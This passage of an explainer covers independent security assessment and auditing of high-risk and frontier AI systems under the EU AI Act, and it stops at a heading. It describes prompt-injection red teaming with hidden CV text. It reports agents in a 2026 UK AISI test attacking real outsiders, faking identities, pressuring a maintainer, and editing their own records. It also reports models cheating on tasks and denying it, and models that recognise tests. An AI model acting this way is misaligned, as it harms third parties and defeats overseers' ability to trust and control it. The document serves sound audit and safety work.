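# Independent security assessment and audit of high-risk AI systems, compared with mandatory conformity procedures

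## What do "independent assessment", "audit" and "conformity assessment" mean?

In an independent security assessment, outside experts examine how someone could attack, steal, tamper with or misuse an AI system, and how well its defences hold. A mandatory conformity procedure is a set of steps that a product's maker must take by law to show, before selling the product, that it meets legal requirements. Both give people who did not build a system some reason to trust it. Security assessment comes from computing, where companies hire specialists to break into their own networks, while conformity procedures come from product law and in the European Union cover goods such as machinery, toys and medical devices.

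The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends the conformity procedure to some AI systems. Outsiders who examine the inner workings of the leading AI companies' systems usually do so under a private contract with the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of those companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

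People in both fields use "assessment", "audit" and "certification" loosely. A company that announces an audit may mean a week of testing by its own staff or a months-long examination by outsiders, so the terms need defining first.

### Who does the checking

The standard definitions are in *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that the European standards bodies adopted without changes. It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, for instance in a law, a standard or a contract. The thing assessed can be a product, a data set, a design, a person, an organisation or a claim. Showing that a system does not meet the requirements also counts as conformity assessment.

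ISO sorts assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own work, as when a bicycle company tests the brakes on its bicycles. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the result, as when a supermarket sends staff to inspect a supplier's kitchen. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result, as when a laboratory crash-tests helmets for a manufacturer it has no ties to.

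An outside assessor is not always a third party. If a consultant checks a product on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control, ISO counts the work as first-party. Assessments by consumer organisations and by regulators who enforce consumer-protection law are second-party, because these bodies represent the people who use the product.

ISO also defines independence narrowly, as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. It defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. A fee from the maker does not by itself disqualify an assessor under either definition. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Brundage and colleagues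 want more than ISO's definition requires. They would have auditors disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between audit firms and AI companies, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the company under audit.

### What the checker does

Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. ISO's everyday example is a blood test. A test produces a measurement, such as a face-recognition system's error rate, and someone still has to decide whether that figure is good enough.

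In an inspection, the inspector examines something and determines whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. The regular check of a fire extinguisher is an example.

An audit gathers information and evaluates how far its subject meets requirements that the parties set beforehand. A familiar example is an accountant checking a company's books against accounting rules. Audits suit things that cannot be tested directly, such as how a company approves changes to its software.

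Certification is a third party's written assurance that something meets specific requirements. For example, the organic label on a jar of honey is based on certification by a body that checked the producer. When the maker issues the statement itself, ISO calls it a declaration. Buyers easily confuse the two because either can appear as a mark on a box.

Accreditation is a formal attestation that an assessment body is competent to do a particular task, for example that a medical laboratory can run the blood tests it sells. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from two European standards organisations, describes accreditation as "the last level of public control". Competence in one activity does not imply competence in another, and testing laboratories,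 inspection bodies and product certifiers each work to a different ISO standard. CEN-CENELEC identify the product certifiers' standard as the preferred one for third-party assessment of high-risk AI.

These activities happen in sequence. Someone selects what to examine, then tests, inspects or audits it. Someone then reviews whether that work was adequate, decides whether it demonstrates conformity, and then issues a statement. A good test result is therefore not enough for a certificate. According to ISO, even a certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

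Writers on AI use "audit" in a related but wider sense. Brundage and colleagues say an assessment can involve evaluation (measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it) and verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true). They define an audit as a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance. Their proposed "frontier AI audit" also requires the auditor to be a third party with deep access to information that the company does not publish. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as an adversary would, can supply evidence for an audit, but it becomes part of one only when somebody compares the findings with stated criteria and reports a conclusion.

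An audit's criteria matter as much as the auditor. A company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before a release will pass any check of that claim, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as their own promises. Their proposal also defines four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

### Compulsory does not mean independent

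A check can be required by law or voluntary, and either kind can be done by an outsider or in-house. There are examples of all four combinations in AI.

| | The maker checks | An outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | An AI company runs safety tests that no law demands and publishes the results in a system card, its report on a new model | The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test a new model before release, by agreement with its developer |
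| Compulsory | The provider of a program that screens job applicants assesses it against the AI Act and declares that it conforms (from December 2027) | A notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated for the task, assesses a face-recognition system whose provider has not fully applied the official European standards (from December 2027) |

The lower left cell holds a large part of the EU's high-risk category. Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas of use that can make a system high-risk. For seven of them, including education, employment and law enforcement, *Article 43* (European Commission online edition) requires providers to follow internal control, a self-assessment procedure that involves no notified body. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider that has fully applied the official standards may choose internal control. High-risk systems that belong to regulated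 products, such as medical devices, follow the procedures for those products instead.

Under internal control, the provider verifies its own quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for design, testing, changes and monitoring, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the legal text. It then examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements and verifies its design and development process. Before these checks, the provider decides in the first instance whether its system is high-risk. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on sale, supervise that decision.

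The compulsory self-assessment has legal force, but nobody outside the developer has to check the system before it is sold. Voluntary outside assessment provides that check without the legal force. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes' tests with finding safety issues that developers then fixed before release. But they observe that when an outside assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what gets published.

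Some "voluntary" assessments are conditions of a sale. For example, a hospital may refuse to buy an AI system without an outside report, even though no statute requires one. Brundage and colleagues would like governments to use their own purchasing in this way.

### High-risk AI and frontier AI

European law places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, while proposals in the United States more often concern "frontier" AI. The two terms mean different things, and people often confuse them in transatlantic arguments about audits.

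The EU classes an AI system as high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It can fall under the Annex III list, or it can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the law on that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. An AI component that stops a machine before it injures someone could qualify the second way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

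Jacobs and colleagues argue that the product route to high-risk classification borrows its idea of risk from older laws and so fails to take proper account of risks specific to AI. A system listed in Annex III is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. General-purpose systems are harder to classify this way. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the marketing promotes those uses. The guidelines are not binding,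 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. As the technology advances, a model that counts as frontier today may no longer count next year, even if it hasn't changed. Other definitions use the computing power or money spent on a model, but Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because they think it tracks risk more directly.

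A simple program that ranks job applications can thus be high-risk without being near the frontier. Even the most capable model is not high-risk because of its capability alone, but it becomes high-risk if its developer sells it for ranking applicants. The AI Act deals with powerful models separately. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

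The two terms also cover different things. A conformity procedure examines a system with a stated purpose before it is sold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses internally but never sells, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and staff can misuse it.

### What security covers

Security for ordinary software means keeping intruders away from a program and its data. An AI system needs this too, but it also has weaknesses that come from how models learn and process inputs. A full security assessment would cover at least the following.

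- Ordinary software flaws are mistakes in the code around the model, such as a faulty login check, that let an intruder in as they would with any program.
- Poisoned training data is material that someone has planted or altered so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not want.
- Manipulated inputs are images, sounds or texts that an attacker has changed, sometimes very slightly, so that the model makes a mistake.
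- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user.
- Extraction is the recovery of private training data, or of a working imitation of the model, from the answers the model gives.
- Theft of model weights is the copying of the numbers that a model learned in training, which lets the thief run it without the developer's safeguards.
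- Misuse is the harmful use of a system that works as designed, for example to commit fraud or prepare a cyberattack.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model may behave as expected on data like those it was built for and still give unintended outputs when someone perturbs the input. A good test score can therefore mislead, because average accuracy on normal data doesn't measure how the model responds to manipulated inputs.

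The law already covers some of these threats. *Article 15*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's security provision, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, manipulated inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not mention prompt injection, although the general duty looks wide enough to include it. An assessor who tested only the listed attacks could therefore pass a system that follows instructions hidden in an email from an outsider. Misuse by a paying customer fits the provision less well, since that customer is neither unauthorised nor necessarily exploiting a flaw.

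## How is an independent security assessment of an AI system carried out?

Because the AI Act's list of attacks is incomplete, an assessment begins with a decision about what to attack and what would count as a failure. No single procedure is mandatory for assessors. Most take their order of steps from ordinary security consulting and add checks on the model, its training data and its weights.

In an invented example, a small company sells a CV-screening tool to a retailer that receives 50,000 job applications a year. Applicants upload a file to a web portal. A program extracts the text and passes it, with the company's instructions, to a large language model that the company rents from a supplier. The model returns a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters read the highest-scoring applications first. Before renewing its contract, the retailer wants an outside report on whether applicants or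 criminals can tamper with the tool.

### Agreeing what to attack

The assessor and the company first write a set of criteria and a scope statement, which lists the systems, versions and sites to be examined. For the CV tool, the scope might include the portal, the extraction program, the instructions, the rented model, the stored CVs and the administrators' accounts. One criterion might be that no applicant can raise a score by ten points or more with text that a recruiter cannot see.

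This step usually fails because it leaves something out. The company may want to exclude the model because it belongs to the supplier, even though hidden instructions take effect in the model. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole system. The step is also weak when the company chooses its own criteria.

Next comes the threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. For the CV tool it could have four entries:

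- an applicant who wants an interview and can only upload a file
- a criminal who wants the personal data in the stored CVs
- an employee of the company who has an administrator's account and a grudge
- an outsider who tampers with a piece of software that the company downloads from someone else

Assessors who copy the threat model from their last assessment tend to miss attackers with legitimate access, such as employees. If the system being tested is an AI agent, which acts on computers by itself over many steps, the threat model should also include the agent. A British test in July 2026 went wrong partly because its threat model left the agent out.

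The client and the assessor agree a contract before any attack, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. The contract sets the dates, the confidentiality terms, who may publish the results and how much of the system's inner workings the assessor may see. This level of access limits what anyone can conclude afterwards. The assessor then uses the contract to draw up rules of engagement, which list permitted and forbidden targets, an emergency telephone number and the conditions for stopping. A client can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The CV company cannot give permission to attack its model supplier's servers, so the assessor needs the supplier's consent or has to record that the servers were not tested. Another common problem is that accounts and documents arrive late, and the wait uses up half the testing time.

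### Reading the design, then attacking it

In the document and architecture review, the assessor reads the technical files, interviews the engineers, and produces a list of claims to test and a diagram of where data enters, who handles it and where it goes. The CV tool's diagram shows that the model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's text as one stream of words. This makes prompt injection possible, because the model has no reliable way to distinguish the company's instructions from sentences in a CV.

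An AI system's documents describe what its developers meant to build, which may differ from what they built. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a full cycle of assessment, repair and reassessment of a program that reads emotions from faces, based on a catalogue of questions from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. The first pass showed that the data sets held too little information on race and age to judge fairness. When the researchers then tested the program, they found further faults in its documentation, test procedures and consistency of performance. They studied only one system, which they had rebuilt themselves, and assessed its reliability and fairness but not its security. Still, there is little reason to expect security documents to be more accurate.

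In penetration testing, a method familiar to banks and hospitals, testers attack the system's ordinary software, such as the login page, the file upload, the cloud storage and the interfaces between programs. They write up each flaw with the steps that reproduce it. In the CV example, a tester changes one number in a web address and reads another applicant's file. Weak penetration tests only report the results of an automated scan, or they run on a test copy that lacks the live system's connections. Even a thorough test can miss prompt injection, because an applicant can hide an instruction to the AI in a CV without breaking a login or exploiting a coding mistake.

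Red teaming of the model includes testing whether it follows instructions planted in a file, such as a job applicant's CV. The testers write the instructions in white text on a white background, put them in the file's hidden properties, or phrase them as a quotation from a former employer. They should log every input, output and setting so that others can repeat the attack and count how often it works.

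The team has to define a successful attack in advance, or its count of successes will be meaningless. A language model may give the same CV a 71 on one run and a 76 on the next. The team therefore scores each CV several times with and without the hidden text, and counts the attack as a success only if the score rises by more than it normally varies between runs. Red teams also fail when they reuse attacks from the internet that the model's developer has already trained it to resist.

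Determined attackers have generally been able to break AI models' safeguards. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute's evaluations of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one for every 29 attempts. Every model was vulnerable, although most attempts failed.

### What 300 clean trials prove

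Suppose the red team sends 300 manipulated CVs through the tool and none meets the definition of a success. If the trials are independent and each CV has the same chance p of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300.

The assessor looks for the largest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. By convention, this is the value at which a clean run would have a 5% probability. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%. Statisticians use the shortcut 3/n, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Here it gives 3/300, or 1%, as a 95% upper bound on the success rate.

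With 50,000 applications a year, a one per cent success rate would produce 500 manipulated results if every applicant tried the trick, or 25 if one in twenty did. The true rate may be zero, so a clean test doesn't justify a forecast of 500. But 300 trials are too few to rule out 500, and a report of "no successful manipulation in 300 attempts" will reassure most buyers more than it should.

Tighter bounds require many more trials. With no successes in 3,000 trials, the bound falls to 0.1%, or 50 results a year if everybody tries. Lowering it below one result a year on the same assumption would take more than 150,000 trials without a success, three times the number of real applications. A single success among the original 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or close to 800 results a year.

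The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If the team wrote ten hidden sentences and pasted each into 30 CVs, and each sentence works either in every CV or in none, then the 300 tests count as only ten trials. If no attack succeeds in ten trials, the upper bound on the success rate is about 26%.

An attacker who adapts is a more serious problem for an assessment than a small sample. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that test results support statistical predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set as the test. A job applicant can practise on a trial account or a similar public model, dropping what fails and keeping what works, so his attack is not a random draw from the red team's collection. If 1% of variants succeed, somebody who tries 300 different ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.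 He can then post the successful sentence on a forum, and the success rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%. Running more tests from the same collection won't fix this. The assessor needs a red team that also adapts, with a stated budget of time and skill, and should report the result as "this team did not succeed in ten days" instead of as a rate.

The bound also stops applying when the supplier updates the model. The 300 trials tested one combination of model, instructions and extraction program. A new version has its own p, and the old trials give information about it only if we assume that the two versions behave alike, which is in doubt.

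A successful attack is much stronger evidence, because one reproducible case proves that the weakness exists in the version tested, whatever the other 299 trials showed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* similarly argues that evaluations can establish a minimum for a system's dangerous capabilities from the tasks it completes, but not a maximum from the tasks it fails.

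### Checking data, suppliers and stored weights

Some attacks happen long before an applicant uploads anything, so the assessor traces where the training data, the model and the software packages came from, and who could have altered them on the way. This data and supply-chain check produces an inventory of components, with a digital fingerprint for each file so that later changes can be detected.

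Suppose the CV company adjusted its rented model with 20,000 past hiring decisions, and someone had planted 50 false ones among them. A reviewer who reads 200 records at random has a 60% chance of seeing none of the 50. Reading samples is therefore a weak defence. Checking who had permission to add records and whether the logs match helps more. Inventories also tend to stop at the first supplier, who may have bought the data from someone else.

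The assessor then checks where the model's weights are stored and who can copy them. For the CV company, this mostly means getting evidence from the supplier. At a frontier developer, it is one of the largest parts of the assessment. The assessor compares the list of people who should have access with the permissions the systems actually grant, and tries to copy a file using an account that should not be able to. The usual mistake is to read only the access policy. Actual permissions tend to differ from the policy for backups, research machines and the accounts of departed contractors.

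The blocking measures in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include security for model weights, isolation of models during training and evaluation, and review of code changes. An outside assessor can turn each into a checkable question, such as whether anyone can approve their own code change.

### Rating, repair and report

After the attacks, the assessor must rank the findings. Many assessors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage follows. The flaw in the web address would score high, since any applicant could use it to read other people's CVs. Hidden text is harder to rate because it works only some of the time and the harm falls on honest applicants, who drop down the ranking. The scoring system was not built to measure that kind of damage. A company may also bargain over the ratings when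 it knows that its customer will see the report. A written reason for each rating makes later changes easier to spot.

The company then repairs what it can, and the assessor tests again. Suppose the company's engineers delete any sentence containing the words "rate this candidate". The original attack now fails, so a retest that only repeats it will pass. A useful retest tries new wordings and checks what the repair has broken. If the engineers instead strip out all white text, they may delete the headings from CVs that use white letters on a coloured panel, and those applicants will lose points for a design choice. This step produces a list of findings marked fixed, partly fixed or accepted. It often fails because nobody budgeted for it.

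The assessment ends with a report. Brundage and colleagues want it to have a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They argue that the company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives should receive the full text, and outsiders can receive a version without the sensitive details.

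They also want every finding to have conditions of validity and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. For the CV tool, the conditions would cover the model version, the instructions, the extraction program and the accepted file types. A change to any of them would require new tests. Things that change more slowly, such as how the company approves changes, could wait for a periodic review.

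Findings about what a model cannot do become outdated especially quickly. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability. A report that called a model safe because it could not finish an older, easier network would need to display its date prominently.

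### What the standards and certificates cover

A company asked for a security report may send a certificate instead. The CV company could send the retailer's purchasing department two genuine certificates even if no one had ever tested its system with hidden text in a CV.

The more common one is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to identify its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility, audit itself and correct what it finds. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in an annex, and the organisation must explain in writing which it applies and which it leaves out. An outside certifier checks that this system exists and that staff follow it. The organisation also proposes what the certificate covers, which may include its head office and data centre but not the product. The certificate is useful evidence on staff access,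 backups and incident handling, but the standard contains no test for prompt injection or poisoned training data.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. An organisation must set a policy for AI, assess its risks and its effects on people, and keep control of its systems from design to retirement. Autischer and colleagues point out that it is a standard for managing an organisation and gives no technical specification for an individual AI system. A certificate therefore does not establish compliance with the AI Act, which relies on separate European standards for its product requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what certification bodies need, including staff who understand AI, before they audit organisations against 42001. It should make the certificates more dependable, but the audits still assess management and do not test products.

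Suppose the auditor for 42001 visits the CV company. She confirms that it has a procedure for finding and treating AI risks, then picks out a few records to check that staff used it. One reads "prompt injection: tested in March, no issues". This counts in the company's favour, but she has no duty to find out whether the test consisted of 300 varied attacks or three, and she does not try one herself. The red team might break the tool in an afternoon and learn nothing about whether the company will notice the next weakness. A buyer who wants to know about both the tool's security and the company's ability to manage risks needs both an audit and a red-team test.

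The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looser. Version 1.0, published in January 2023, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The framework is voluntary and has no pass mark or official certificate, so someone else still has to check a company's claim that it is "aligned with NIST". A profile published in July 2024 applies the framework to generative AI. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which is another reason for a report to name the version it used.

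NIST gives more specific security guidance in a preliminary draft from December 2025, which applies its older Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It helps an organisation prioritise security outcomes, but does not prescribe which attacks a tester should run or how many successful attacks are too many.

Testers get more direct help from two public catalogues. MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies, and its maintainers add to it as new attacks appear. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, publishes short lists of leading risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first, and a list for AI agents followed in December 2025.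 Both catalogues help testers avoid omissions when writing a threat model, but neither gives the likelihood of an attack on a particular system. Neither comes with a certificate, and a system described as "tested against the OWASP Top 10" may have faced only one attempt under each heading.

### When the test itself caused the incident

Even careful assessors can cause damage. The clearest case so far involves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more experience testing frontier models than almost any other organisation.

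In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks, an old one and a new one, as tests of hacking skill. An agent had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. The testers gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most a model could do.

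In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The project's developers had no connection to the test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, the task instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended route. After permitted methods failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and it planned to plant code there for the machine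 to download.

The agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no harm. But AISI reports that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on alert people, with no technical barrier as a backup.

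The agents' actions began on 25 July. No one had set up monitoring of the evaluation itself, and AISI's security team noticed them only on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Most of the causes that AISI lists belong to the early steps of an engagement. The rules did not forbid the agents from using the open internet against outsiders or deceiving people. A configuration error made the task nearly impossible in a number of runs, but this only partly explains the misbehavior, since agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and did not revisit that decision soon enough, and its threat model in effect did not include the agent as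 a source of risk.

An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Runs that share accounts are not independent trials, so a success rate calculated from them would be misleading even if nobody outside had been harmed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which Claude models got into real outside systems during evaluations built by a single partner. The testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which dated from January and came to light in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else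 as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses the difference between the accidental connection and AISI's deliberate choice. That difference matters little to the people whose systems were affected, and a barrier outside the agent's control would have helped in both cases.

Telling the agent to leave real people alone would probably have helped, but later experiments suggest that it would not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run at AISI with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real maintainer on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the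 summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers note that a tester would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might have more effect.

Timing also seems to matter. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from early starting points. The figure fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. These are simulations, and language models did much of the scoring. If the pattern holds, a monitor that can halt a run in its first minutes is far more useful than a late warning.

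Full simulation removes the danger to outsiders, and AISI has since used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, testers used another language model to simulate the whole outside world. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 such scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while two models never did.

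Completely isolating an agent makes the test less realistic, so it is harder for an assessor to say how the agent would act outside it. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results, so it may behave differently on a real network. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, and the researchers could not tell whether the models behaved better or were just better at guessing that they were in a test.

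AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. In its summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) adopts the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It has also given transcripts to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review of the incident.

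Even with better containment, a developer may release a model without an independent test. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model in the incident, without first submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had skipped that step. AISI's researchers included Mythos 5.1 in their later simulations, where it tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, but customers were already using it by then.

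## How much can an auditor conclude from the access it is given?

A developer that agrees to an outside assessment also decides how much the assessor may see. Some assessors can only send a model questions and read its replies, while others study its internal calculations or work on site at the company. An assessor can rule out only the problems that its access would have let it notice.

### What each kind of access reveals

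Black-box access lets an assessor send inputs to a system and study the outputs. An assessor with this access to the CV-screening tool can test whether a particular hidden sentence raises an applicant's score, but cannot find out whether someone planted a secret trigger phrase in the training data, because the assessor would have to guess the phrase.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least inputs chosen by the auditor, a method that works on any kind of model, and evidence from the system itself instead of from a description of it. Even with this access, the auditor may not be testing the model it thinks it is. Brundage and colleagues report that overloaded providers have swapped in weaker or compressed models without telling evaluators, and that updates during a test have invalidated earlier results.

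Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system reached its output. The assessor might see the probabilities the model assigned to different words, some of its internal activity, or its chain of thought (the working notes that many models write before they answer). In the CV example, the notes could show whether the model treated the hidden sentence as an instruction from the company or identified it as a trick and ignored it. The assessor still couldn't tell how easily a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy of the model, because the assessor has no copy to experiment on.

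An auditor needs access to a model's chain of thought because the model's own account of its conduct is unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models cheated when AISI gave them a set of hacking tasks. Most did not admit it when asked. Chains of thought are useful evidence, but they can also leave things out, so they don't settle what a model was doing.

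White-box access covers the model's weights, its full internal activity and its architecture. An assessor with the weights can retrain a copy and measure how much work it takes to remove the safeguards, which indicates how harmful a theft would be. But the likelihood of a theft depends on servers, passwords and staff, which the assessor can't examine through the weights. Assessing it requires what Brundage and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, meaning logs, source code, training records and internal documents.

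In 2024 people still argued about whether black-box access was enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) held that it was not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* could still describe black-box results as guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, but that no longer holds for models that recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra did in most of AISI's simulated runs. Several developers have also since let outsiders see much more than a model's replies, and the harder question now is often how much of what they see they may publish.

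### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make this difference visible. The dates in the table are their estimates from that month, and all except the first assume new investment.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness | Could it detect deliberate deception? |
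|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with chains of thought; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities, some red teaming, a few interviews | Possible now | No. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records, interviews across the company | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the audited model is the one customers use | Early to mid-2026 | Rarely. It can expose cherry-picked results but not sustained concealment |
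| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; tracking what the company's chips are used for | Possibly early 2027 | Mostly, unless someone has compromised the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware; inspections at short notice | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 | Yes, except by completely new methods of evasion |

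Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They envision using AAL-4 for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

The levels are modeled on those in accounting, which has two main grades of assurance. For limited assurance, an accountant asks questions, compares figures and reports finding no sign that the accounts were wrong. For reasonable assurance, the grade of a full financial audit, the auditor gathers more direct evidence and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair.

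AAL-1 takes its name and cautious wording from limited assurance, the lower grade in financial auditing. An auditor at this level would typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call such work an audit. AAL-2 is closer to reasonable assurance because its auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. The match is loose, because financial auditors check accounts against detailed, settled rules, and AI has few such rules.

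Even reasonable assurance does not guarantee that there is no fraud. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the public's belief that it does. Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, and conclude that AI auditors must either say openly that they did not look for deception or get unusually deep access. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are therefore meant to achieve more than an ordinary financial audit.

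### How a correct finding can mislead

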